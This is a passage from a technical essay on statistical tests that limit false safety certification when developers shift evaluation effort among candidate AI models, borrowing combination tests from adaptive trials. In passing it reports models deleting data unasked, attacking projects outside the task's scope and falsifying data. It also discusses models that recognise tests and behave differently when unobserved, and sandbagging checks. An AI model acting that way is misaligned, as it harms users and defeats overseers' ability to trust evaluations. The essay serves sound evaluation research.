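# Controlling false safety certification when test effort shifts between candidate AI models: combination tests from adaptive trial design

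## False safety certificates and shifting test effort

Developers test an AI model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before they release it. They measure, for instance, how often it helps with a request it should refuse or deletes files that nobody asked it to touch. Training usually leaves a developer with several versions of a model, and testing every version thoroughly is expensive. The developer therefore has a reason to look at the early results, run the remaining tests on the versions that still look promising, and then declare one of them safe enough to release.

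A similar situation arises in clinical trials when a drug company compares several treatments, looks at the first patients' results, and gives later patients the treatments that seem to work. Statisticians have developed methods for such trials, including combination tests, that cap the chance of approving a useless drug. The same methods might cap the chance of declaring an unsafe AI model safe, though no frontier developer appears to have published such a test of its release candidates.

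### A safety test as a count of failures

A *candidate model* is any version or checkpoint the developer might release. An *item* is one test task or prompt the developer gives to a candidate and scores as failure or no failure. The candidate's true failure rate is the share of items it would fail if the developer could draw items from the same source forever. The developer sees only a sample, perhaps 1 failure in 40 items, which could easily come from a true rate of 1% or of 8%.

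The *safety threshold*, $p_0$, is the failure rate at or above which a candidate counts as unsafe, and is 5% in the running example. Setting it requires a judgement about harm that statistics cannot supply, but statistical methods can limit how often a developer wrongly concludes that a candidate's failure rate is below the threshold.

The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that is rejected only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is the *unsafe hypothesis*, that the candidate's true failure rate is 5% or more. The developer certifies the candidate by rejecting this hypothesis. Suppose the developer tests the candidate on 59 items and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were exactly 5% and the items' outcomes were independent, the candidate would pass all 59 with probability $0.95^{59} = 0.0485$. This is the *p-value*, the probability,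 if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as favourable to the candidate as the one observed. One failure in 59 items gives a p-value of 0.20, and no failures in 40 items gives 0.13.

The calculation uses a failure rate of exactly 5% because that is the hardest case. A candidate with a higher failure rate is less likely to produce a clean run, so a rule that limits false certification for the borderline candidate also limits it for every worse one.

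By convention, the developer rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is 5% or less. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a *type I error*. Here it is a *false certification*, in which the developer declares a candidate safe although its failure rate is at or above the threshold. A test has level 5% if the probability of false certification is at most 5% for every unsafe failure rate. A developer testing at this level with no failures allowed needs 59 items, because 58 items without a failure give a p-value of 5.1%. If the developer allows one failure, it needs 93 items, and a candidate exactly at the threshold then has a 5.0% chance of passing.

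The 5% is the maximum rate at which the procedure would certify unsafe candidates over repeated use. A p-value of 4.85% does not mean that the candidate has a 4.85% chance of being unsafe. If all of a developer's candidates were unsafe, every certificate it issued would be false, even though it would certify no more than 5% of the candidates it tested.

### Why the null hypothesis has to be "unsafe"

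A developer could instead make "this candidate is safe" the null hypothesis and hold the candidate back only if there were enough failures to reject that hypothesis. The 5% would then limit how often the developer holds back a safe model. That mistake costs money, but the guarantee should limit how often the developer certifies an unsafe model.

Worse, the reversed test gives the developer a reason to test less. With ten items, the developer would need at least three failures to reject "safe" at the 5% level. A candidate with a true failure rate of 20%, four times the threshold, produces fewer than three failures in 68% of such tests, and the developer would then release it. Running fewer items makes a release easier still, and a developer that ran none would always release. When the null hypothesis is "unsafe", the developer instead has a reason to test more. Ten items without a failure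 give a p-value of 0.60, which is too high to certify the candidate, so the developer has to collect more evidence.

OpenAI made a similar but broader point about its own tests in a September 2026 note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that reports on the model's tests and risks: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The company was mainly concerned with whether good behaviour in tests carries over to other settings, which no choice of null hypothesis can settle. But a small sample without failures is weak evidence even about the tested setting, and a null hypothesis that the model is unsafe accounts for this in the calculation.

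The safeguard also blocks many good candidates. A model with a true failure rate of 1% gets through 59 items without a failure only 55% of the time. In the other 45% of cases, the developer cannot certify the model even though its failure rate is well below the threshold.

### One more batch of tests

Suppose the 59 items produce exactly one failure. The developer knows that a test of 93 items allowing at most one failure would also have been valid, so it runs 34 more. If none of those fail, it certifies the candidate with "1 failure in 93 items, level 5%". Every number in that statement is accurate. The developer has hidden no data, and it has run more tests than it first planned.

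Yet the true chance of a false certification is now 7.5%. A borderline candidate can get its certificate by two routes. It can pass the first 59 items cleanly, which has probability 4.85%. Or it can fail exactly one of the 59 and then pass all of the next 34:

$$59 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{58} \times 0.95^{34} = 0.0263$$

The two routes exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to 7.48%.

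The two rules each have a level of at most 5%, but together they exceed 5%, even though both use the same items, because the developer skips tests that could have counted against the candidate. A borderline candidate that passes the first 59 items would fail two or more of the next 34 about half the time (51%), and so miss the 93-item standard. A developer committed to 93 items would see those failures. The developer in the example stops after a clean 59, and runs the additional 34 only when they can turn a refusal into a certificate.

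The temptation is real, because the flexible procedure is the better one by every measure except the error rate:

| Procedure | Chance of certifying a borderline candidate (true rate 5%) | Chance of certifying at least one of five independent borderline candidates | Chance of certifying a good candidate (true rate 1%) | Average number of items for the good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 items, no failure allowed | 4.85% | 22% | 55% | 59 |
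| 93 items, one failure allowed | 5.0% | 23% | 76% | 93 |
| 59 items, then 34 more after exactly one failure | 7.5% | 32% | 79% | 70 |

The developer certifies slightly more good candidates than it would with a fixed plan of 93 items, and uses about a quarter fewer items on them. But its false-certification rate is 1.5 times the rate it states.

The developer could also continue past 93 items, because a rule that allows two failures in 124 items also has a level just under 5%. If the developer responds to one further failure among the 34 by running another 31 items and applying this third rule, the false certification rate rises to 8.4%. A developer that kept testing until it got a pass, applying the appropriate 5% rule after every batch, would eventually certify any borderline candidate.

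These figures are all for a candidate right at the threshold. A candidate that fails 10% of items passes the two-step procedure only about 0.2% of the time, so the inflated error mostly lets through models that are somewhat too unsafe. How reassuring this is depends on how the developer chose the threshold. If expected harm becomes unacceptable at a 5% failure rate, the test is meant to stop models just above that rate.

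### Several candidates

Each additional candidate gives the developer another chance to issue a false certificate. The *familywise error rate* is the probability of at least one false certification across all candidates. If five borderline candidates each go through the two-step procedure, and their results are independent, the familywise error rate is $1 - (1 - 0.0748)^5$, or about 32%. With the rule of 59 clean items, which is valid for a single candidate, the rate is still 22%.

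Versions of the same model are not independent in practice, because they share most of their training and probably fail many of the same items. The 32% therefore only illustrates the case of five unrelated candidates. If all five responded identically, the rate would be 7.5%, and it can never exceed 37%, the sum of the five separate rates. A developer that does not know how strongly its candidates resemble one another cannot count on a rate near 7.5%.

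Moving the test effort makes the problem harder to see. In the running example, the developer begins with 40 items for each of five candidates. If all five are again borderline and independent, there is a 50% chance that at least one shows no failure in its 40 items. The developer picks such a candidate, at random if there are several, drops the rest and runs 19 more items. With probability $0.95^{19}$, or 38%, those are clean as well. The developer can then publish a certificate at a stated level of 4.85%, based on no failures in 59 items. The overall chance of this outcome is 18.8%. An outsider who sees only the 59 clean items cannot tell this certificate from one that came from testing a single model once, so any valid method must count every candidate that the developer tested.

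A common way to account for multiple candidates is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of candidates, so each of five candidates would have to pass at 1%. This accounts for the number of candidates, provided that each separate p-value is correct. *Adaptive allocation*, in which the developer uses results already seen to decide which candidates get the next items and how many, can make the p-values themselves wrong. The developer that added 34 items after one failure had only one candidate, so a Bonferroni correction would have left its 5% level unchanged.

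Robertson and Wason (2019), in *Familywise error control in multi‐armed response‐adaptive trials*, demonstrated the effect with simulated drug trials. They compared two treatments with a control, giving 60 patients the control and dividing another 60 between the treatments. Only treatment 2 worked. After five patients on each treatment, every new patient received treatment 1 until its average result rose above a set threshold, and all later patients received treatment 2. The rule therefore stopped testing treatment 1 when its results looked good by chance. An analyst who applied an ordinary test at the 5% level, ignoring how patients were assigned, would have declared treatment 1 effective in 10.4% of 100,000 simulated trials. When neither treatment worked, the analyst would have made at least one false declaration 7.0% of the time, even after a Bonferroni correction.

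Robertson and Wason designed this rule to inflate the error, and they say that nobody would use it in a real trial. They also simulated a more realistic scheme, which gradually raised a treatment's share of patients as its results improved. The ordinary tests' error rate stayed below 5% in every scenario they tried, so shifting effort does not always inflate the error. But they object that simulating particular scenarios guarantees nothing about the others. A developer that changes its allocation rule between releases would also have to run new simulations each time.

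### Why developers shift effort at all

If test items were free, the developer could run ten thousand on every candidate, and most of the concerns in this section would hardly matter. Some safety tests are nearly free. For GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Other tests are slow and expensive because they need people. In red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get harmful help out of a model. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much better participants do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. Long agent tasks, where a model works on its own through many steps, need less human time but can use a lot of computing.

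This kind of evidence is scarce, and the trials that produce it have few participants. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic ran a biological uplift trial with five three-person teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and an experienced language-model user. A chemical trial had seven chemists working with the model and three with only the internet. In a separate exercise, six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent experts graded the results. Nobody repeats such studies for every checkpoint. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said that the company may omit "high-effort" work such as uplift trials for models that do not push the capability frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

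*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) uses bandit allocation, which assigns each new human judgement where it will be most informative. All models first go through a short warm-up on the same items. After that, in one version of the method, models with a better current rank are more likely to receive the next item. In simulations on translation benchmarks, this ordered the top models more accurately than an equal split of the same budget. But the method aims only for a correct ranking, which needs no threshold, so a model can rank first even when every model tested is unsafe.

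### What developers report about their snapshots

Developers test several versions before a release and disclose this in their system cards, but they seldom give a full count. The most detailed account is in Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested the final release candidate for catastrophic risk, along with multiple snapshots (versions saved during training) that had broad safety training. It also tested multiple "helpful-only" snapshots, from which it had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Most results in the card come from the final model, but for many of the dangerous-capability tests Anthropic reported the result of the highest-scoring snapshot.

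That selection is cautious. A higher score on a test of dangerous capability indicates more danger, so taking the highest score among several snapshots makes it harder to conclude that the model is harmless. Reporting the *lowest* score would make false safety certificates more likely. Readers can tell which way a developer selected only if the developer discloses it, as Anthropic did here.

The snapshots also differed enough for the choice to matter. In a check for models that deliberately underperform, Anthropic compared successive snapshots of Opus 4.6 on around 200 tasks, each with at least five trials on two or more snapshots. On eight tasks, an earlier snapshot clearly outscored a later one. The later snapshots refused more often on three of those tasks. Anthropic had no clear explanation for two others, though it thought the differences harmless. Comparing 200 tasks with a handful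 of trials each will produce some such differences by chance, and a developer that selects a candidate on early results selects for these chance differences.

Which snapshot gets which test depends on cost. Anthropic ran an expensive search for hidden messages in the model's written reasoning on a snapshot from before the end of training, and expected similar results for the release version. The red-teamers and uplift trials for Mythos 5 used an earlier helpful-only version, and Anthropic notes that it did not directly compare that version's performance with the final model's. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, showed much the same pattern. Several of its chemical and biological results come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and others from the final one. Evidence about one version then has to stand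 in for evidence about another, and no test's significance level accounts for that inference.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) also gives results for more than one version of a model. Depending on the test, it covers up to three configurations: the bare model, the model with the safeguards used in deployment, and a helpful-only variant. These configurations are not competing for release, as five checkpoints might be, but they show that a single model name can cover several versions.

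In these accounts, the developers describe testing several versions and rationing the costly tests. They do not describe moving test items from one release candidate to another as results come in, and the 32% should not be read as an estimate of anyone's actual error rate. Still, the conditions for such shifts are present, because the developers have several versions, can see early results, and find some tests too expensive to run on every version.

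A developer can guarantee that the chance of a false certification is at most 5% by fixing its test plan in advance. It names the candidates, the number of items and the passing rule, divides the 5% among the candidates, and doesn't change the plan in response to early results. For five candidates at 1% each, with no failures allowed, this takes 90 items per candidate, or 450 in all. Many of those items go to versions that anyone would have dropped after seeing the first 40 results. Can the developer use those 40 results to drop the weak candidates and move their items to the strong ones, and still guarantee the 5% limit before testing starts?

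## Stating the unsafe hypothesis and testing one candidate

A developer needs a valid test for a single candidate before it can move items between candidates. A testable safety claim specifies a failure rate that the developer refuses to accept and the kind of item that rate applies to. "This model is safe" is too vague to test, because almost any results are compatible with it.

### Choosing the threshold

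One way to choose $p_0$ is to decide how many failures would be tolerable in deployment. If users give an agent a million tasks each month, a failure rate of 5% means 50,000 failures, and a rate of 0.1% means 1,000. Whether 1,000 is tolerable depends on what each failure does. In its simulation of internal coding tasks, OpenAI flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 0.063% of tasks. A 5% threshold would be far too lenient there, since it could pass a model that misbehaves almost 80 times as often.

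The developer also has to choose the threshold before it sees the data, or it can always find one that the candidate clears. OpenAI concluded from biological tests of its o3 model that its models could not yet give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but were close to doing so. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that OpenAI never explained how the test scores led to that conclusion, or what scores would have changed it.

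The threshold is also specific to a scoring rule. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a judge who also counts borderline answers as harmful will measure a higher failure rate for the same model. So "below 5%" means little until the developer states who or what decides that an item failed.

### The items the claim is about

The same model can be far below a threshold on one set of items and far above it on another. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks in which something in the scene makes a harmless instruction dangerous. In one, the model is told to put everything that needs cooling into a fridge, and one of the things is a *Salmonella* culture. Each task had six versions with the same information about the hazard, ranging from the simplest, a chat question about an imagined robot, to the most realistic,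 step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm, and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash it rose from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase, but a developer could not have known in advance whether its own model would show one.

Small changes in wording can matter too. OpenAI reports results from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra on difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions outside the scope of the task, such as attacks on open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). With a 5% threshold, the verdict therefore depends on which instructions the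 developer's claim is meant to cover.

The developer therefore has to name a source it could, in principle, keep drawing items from, and choose its test items from that source at random. The source might be last month's logged coding tasks or the output of a particular prompt generator. It does not have to resemble ordinary use. OpenAI, for example, builds some of its benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A developer can validly claim a failure rate below 5% on such items, but this is different from claiming that rate for everything users ask.

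A claim that covers several environments at once is harder to support. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) studies when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. For several environments, it relates the number of samples needed to the χ²-radius, a measure of spread. The simpler option is to make a separate claim for each environment, with its own items and threshold.

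### A fixed limit or a comparison with a deployed model

The unsafe hypothesis can take two forms. The running example uses a fixed limit:

$$H_0: p \ge p_0$$

The developer can instead compare the candidate with a model that it already deploys, and count the candidate as unsafe if its failure rate is higher by a margin $\delta$ or more:

$$H_0: p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} \ge \delta$$

In medicine, this second form is called a non-inferiority test. It suits item sets that are harder than real use, because both models are tested on the same items and the developer doesn't need to know what absolute failure rate on them would be acceptable.

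The comparison usually needs more test items, because the developer has to estimate two failure rates. Suppose the candidate's true failure rate is 3%. To have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 5%, the developer needs about 630 items. If the deployed model also fails 3% of items and the margin is two percentage points, the boundary is again 5%, but the developer needs about 900 items for each model, or 1,800 in all. Giving both models the same items can reduce the total if they tend to fail on the same ones. Kaur calculates that a developer needs 3,679 prompts per model to have the same 80% chance of showing a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

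OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 coding tasks, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the two models were equally prone to the flagged behaviour and the flags were independent, a split at least this favourable to Astra would occur about once in 10,000 comparisons. This is strong evidence that Astra is better than Sol on these tasks, but it doesn't establish whether 34 flags is few enough to call Astra safe.

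A baseline can also drift. A developer that accepts each new model if it is less than two points worse than the last could, after five releases, deploy one that is almost ten points worse than the first. A fixed limit does not drift, and a developer that prefers to compare models against a baseline should at least keep the same baseline across releases.

Uplift studies have a natural baseline in the group that works without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that these studies stop treating "no significant difference" as reassurance and instead support safety claims with an equivalence test, which succeeds only if the data show that the effect lies within limits fixed beforehand. The paper also advises against strict corrections for multiple tests, since these can hide real risks. That advice makes sense when the null hypothesis is "no uplift", but when it is "unsafe",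 a lenient correction lets more unsafe models through.

### The exact binomial test

Suppose a candidate answers $n$ items, fails each with probability $p$, and the outcomes are independent. (Prompts written from a common template may violate this, and the formula also takes every score as correct.) One particular sequence with $k$ failures has probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, and there are $\binom{n}{k}$ such sequences. The p-value after $x$ failures adds up the probabilities of every result at least as good for the candidate, calculated at the threshold:

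$$P(X \le x;\, n, p_0) = \sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} p_0^k (1-p_0)^{n-k}$$

The formula needs only $p_0$ because the borderline candidate is the unsafe candidate most likely to be certified, however many failures the rule allows. If each item is given a random number between 0 and 1 and fails when that number is below $p$, raising $p$ can turn a pass into a failure but never a failure into a pass. The chance of $x$ failures or fewer therefore falls as $p$ rises.

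Because failures are whole numbers, the p-value moves in jumps. On 59 items, for example, it rises from 4.85% with no failures to 19.9% with one. No candidate in the running example can earn a certificate from the first stage alone, because even with no failures on the 40 first-stage items, the p-value is 12.9%.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate, by asking which thresholds the data would fail to reject. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound. For a record without failures it takes a simple form, which *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) sets beside the p-value $(1-p_0)^n$:

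$$U = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the level of the test. A clean record on 40 items gives an upper bound of 7.2%, and one on 59 items gives 4.95%, just under the threshold. A record with failures also gives a bound. OpenAI reports that the evaluator Apollo Research ran GPT-6 Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 runs. The exact upper bound is 0.25%, but it applies only to how often Astra would falsify data in that task. Another 10,000 runs of the same task would give no information about other tasks.

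### How many items, and how often a good model passes

For a clean record to certify a candidate, $(1-p_0)^n$ must be no more than $\alpha$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

which for small thresholds and a 5% level is roughly $3/p_0$. A threshold ten times lower takes about ten times as many items.

| Threshold | Clean items needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the threshold | Chance of passing if the true rate is a tenth of the threshold | Items for an 80% chance of passing at half the threshold |
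|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 22% | 74% | about 360, with up to 11 failures |
| 1% | 299 | 22% | 74% | about 1,940, with up to 12 failures |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 22% | 74% | about 19,400, with up to 12 failures |

The *power* of the test is the chance that a safe candidate passes. It is nearly the same in every row because, when the true rate is a fraction $r$ of the threshold, the chance of a clean record is about $\alpha^r$, which doesn't depend on the threshold itself. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $r = 0.5$, the power is about 22%.

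Under the smallest valid test, a candidate that fails half as often as the limit allows will be refused a certificate almost four times out of five. Such a candidate needs about six times as many items to make success likely. A much better candidate needs few extra items. At a 5% threshold, a test of 93 items with one failure allowed will certify a candidate with a true failure rate of 0.5% in 92% of cases. The number of items needed thus depends on how good the candidate is, which the developer doesn't know at the start, and this is a large part of why developers are tempted to use early results.

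### Why normal approximations mislead

Many evaluation reports use the normal distribution to calculate error bars as the observed failure rate $\hat p$ plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the method can be unreliable for small ones. If the model fails no items, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the failure rate were known exactly. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

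For a safety certificate, the error is larger than those 2.5 points suggest, because the approximation is worst when failures are rare. With 40 items and a 5% threshold, a developer using this formula would certify any candidate with no failures, and so would certify 12.9% of borderline candidates. With 59 items, the developer would also certify a candidate with one failure, since the upper limit would be 4.5%, and the false certification rate would be 19.9%, about four times the stated level.

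Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, and consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval too wide. Their advice is reasonable for reporting an ordinary benchmark score, but they judged the intervals by average coverage over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas a certificate has to hold at one particular rate near zero. At that rate, the Wilson interval would certify a candidate after 52 clean items, with a false certification rate of 6.9%. The Bayesian interval with a uniform prior would need 58, with a rate of 5.1%, still slightly over the limit. Only the exact test keeps to the limit at every threshold and sample size, and this requires a wider interval.

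### Testing that a capability is absent

The same test applies when the "failure" is a dangerous capability, such as finding a working exploit. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, observe that developers readily show that a model can do something but seldom show rigorously that it cannot. They treat absence as a claim that the model's success rate is below a threshold $p_0$, derive exact tests and power curves, and apply them to published evaluations. Several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, if a policy needs a success rate below 1% and the evaluators run 40 trials, even zero successes gives a p-value of 67%, so no result could have supported the claim.

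They also offer a sequential test, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. It builds on Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. The evaluator picks a clearly safe rate $p_1$ below $p_0$ and, after each item, updates the logarithm of how much better $p_1$ explains the results than $p_0$ does. After $n$ items with $X_n$ failures, this is

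$$L_n = X_n \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (n - X_n)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

Testing stops with a certificate when $L_n$ reaches an upper boundary, and without one when it falls to a lower boundary. Wald set the upper boundary at $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$ and the lower at $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$, where $\beta$ is the tolerated chance of refusing a candidate whose rate is $p_1$. These boundaries are approximate, but raising the upper one to $\ln(1/\alpha)$ makes the limit on false certification strict. The ratio is an e-value, a kind of evidence measure, so for a borderline candidate it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

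In the running example, with $p_1$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 20%, each clean item adds 0.041 and each failure subtracts 1.61, as much as 39 clean items add. A candidate that never fails gets its certificate after 73 items. That is 41% fewer than the 124 items in a fixed test with similar power, which allows two failures. For a candidate with a true failure rate of 1%, the sequential test takes about 98 items on average, 21% fewer than the fixed test.

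The developer that ran 34 more items after one failure in 59 looked at its results before deciding whether to continue, and its error rate rose to 7.5%. The sequential test also allows a look at the results, after every item, but its error rate stays below 5% because it requires stronger evidence from the start. A model with no failures must pass 73 items instead of 59.

### What a clean red-team record proves

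Kaur applies this arithmetic to eight public test suites and judges them more favourably than many critics of safety benchmarks do. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to hold false certification below 5% for harms that an unsafe model would produce 1% of the time. Passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, puts a model's failure rate below 0.57%. None of the eight suites is large enough for harms that occur 0.1% of the time. A model that produces harm at that rate would still pass every prompt in AdvBench 59.4% of the time, and all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT 73.1% of the time.

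Kaur also asks how far a clean record should move someone's beliefs, which is a different question from how often a procedure errs. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A run of 299 clean items, which just passes at the 5% level, has a 5% chance of occurring at the higher rate and a 22% chance at the lower one. It therefore cuts the odds in favour of the higher rate by a factor of about 4.5, which is fairly modest evidence. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean items, and cutting them a hundredfold takes 915. A regulator that starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay would need the 915. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, it would need 9,204.

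In one of Kaur's comparisons, a clean record on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm when the rate in question is 1%. But as Kaur notes later, a single failure also counts in the model's favour at that rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that favourable evidence can outweigh unfavourable evidence. At 0.1%, a single failure is evidence against the model, and it is stronger than the evidence a clean record provides in the model's favour.

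Counting prompts makes no sense for expert red-teaming. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last answer, has carried out one trial, and how much evidence it gives depends on whether the expert would have succeeded against a dangerous model. In Kaur's illustration, if a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If it succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure gives very little evidence. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, a developer needs a reference model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but hardly ever report how often their red-teamers succeed against them.

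These numbers apply only to the items that were sampled. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. But if a model does harm only in situations that the test almost never samples, a clean test record places no upper limit on its failure rate in deployment.

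### Models that recognise the test

A model that can tell a test from real use could create that situation. For example, a candidate might recognise 95% of test items and behave well on all of them, but fail 20% of the items it does not recognise. Its failure rate on the test would be 1%, giving it a 55% chance of passing 59 items without a failure. The scores and the p-value would be correct, but the model would fail 20% of the time in deployment, where it sees no tests.

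Current models have some of this ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from deployment. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank them correctly 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, and the newest model in each closed family did best. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such counts may be too low, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 does not always put its awareness into words. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, Apollo Research concluded that because of Astra's awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way.

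How much this awareness changes what models do is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The bias could even run the other way, since a model may behave worse if it believes its actions have no real consequences, as Li and colleagues note.

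Running more items does not remove such a bias, but making the items harder to distinguish from real use might. A developer can measure how distinguishable they are. OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of trajectories, one from real coding traffic and one from its simulation with Astra, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

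## Combining evidence from two stages

A candidate that passes all 40 first-stage items still needs more items, and the developer would like to choose how many after seeing the first results. Pooling the new items with the old ones would then be unsafe, as it was for the developer that ran 34 more items after one failure in 59.

In a *combination test*, the developer computes a separate p-value for each batch and merges the two p-values using a formula chosen before running the first item.

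### The procedure for one candidate

The developer first writes down the unsafe hypothesis, the design of the first stage (40 items from a named source) and the merging formula. It runs the first stage and computes the p-value $p_1$. It may then look at any information, including the failures, the transcripts, the remaining budget and results from unrelated tests. It uses whatever it has learned to design the second stage, and settles that design before running the stage's first item. Finally, it computes $p_2$ from the new items only and merges the two p-values.

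The developer can use any rule to change the sample size at the halfway point, including one that relies on outside information, as Jobjörnsson, Schaak and colleagues (2021) note in *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs*. *Adaptive weight selection for time-to-event data under non-proportional hazards* (2024) applies the same freedom to the choice of the second-stage test.

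The oldest merging formula is Fisher's product rule, which multiplies the p-values and certifies the candidate if the product is small enough. Vandemeulebroecke (2023), in the training slides *Introduction: Adaptive trials & sample size re-calculation*, finds the cutoff geometrically. Suppose for the moment that p-values can take any value between 0 and 1. For a borderline candidate, $(p_1, p_2)$ is then a random point in a square with sides of length 1, and the probability of landing in a region is the region's area. The region where $p_1 p_2 \le c$ has area

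$$c + \int_c^1 \frac{c}{p_1}\,dp_1 = c - c\ln c$$

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $c = 0.0087$.

After 40 items with no failures, $p_1 = 0.1285$, so the developer can certify the candidate if $p_2$ is at most $0.0087/0.1285$, or 0.068. Suppose it then chooses to test 60 more items. If none fail, $p_2 = 0.0461$ and the product is 0.0059, so the developer can certify the candidate. If one fails, $p_2 = 0.192$ and the product is 0.0246, which is above the 0.0087 limit.

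The 6.8% is a value of the *conditional error function* $A(p_1)$, the type I error still available to the second stage given the data so far. For the product rule, $A(p_1)$ is the smaller of $c/p_1$ and 1. The developer can use any valid second-stage test at the 6.8% level, such as 53 items with no failures allowed, 86 with one, or 116 with two. A candidate with a true failure rate of 1% would pass these tests 59%, 79% and 89% of the time. These percentages are the tests' *conditional power*, which statisticians often use to choose the size of the second stage.

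Vandemeulebroecke warns against calculating it from the failure rate seen in the first stage, because the developer then relies on the same small sample twice. In the running example, the observed rate after 40 clean items is zero, which implies that the candidate is certain to pass any of the three tests. If the true rate were 2.5%, its chances of passing would be only 26%, 36% and 44%.

The other common formula is the *inverse normal rule*. It converts each p-value into a z-score, $z = \Phi^{-1}(1-p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A p-value of 5% becomes 1.645, and smaller p-values give higher scores. The developer certifies the candidate if

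$$w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 \ge 1.645, \qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$$

With equal weights, 40 and then 60 clean items give scores of 1.133 and 1.684. The combined score is 1.99, giving a combined p-value of 0.023. With one failure among the 60, the combined p-value is 0.078. The product rule, which calculates the combined p-value as $q(1-\ln q)$ from the product $q$ of the two stages' p-values, gives 0.036 and 0.116 for the same outcomes. At the 5% level, both rules therefore allow certification with no failures but not with one. The inverse normal rule is less strict after a clean first stage. It then requires a second-stage p-value of at most 0.116, so 42 clean items would be enough.

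### Why an unplanned redesign does not raise the error

The usual justification is *conditional invariance*, which requires the second stage's test statistic to have the same distribution under the null hypothesis whatever the earlier data were and whatever design they led to. Jobjörnsson and colleagues illustrate it with an average of normally distributed measurements. The average varies less in a larger sample, but when divided by its standard error, it follows the standard normal distribution at every sample size. An experimenter can therefore choose the second stage's sample size after seeing the first stage without changing the distribution of $p_2$ under the null hypothesis.

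Counts of failures do not quite satisfy this condition, because the values that $p_2$ can take depend on the number of items. A weaker condition is enough, however. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, state it for every $u$ between 0 and 1 and every distribution in the null hypothesis:

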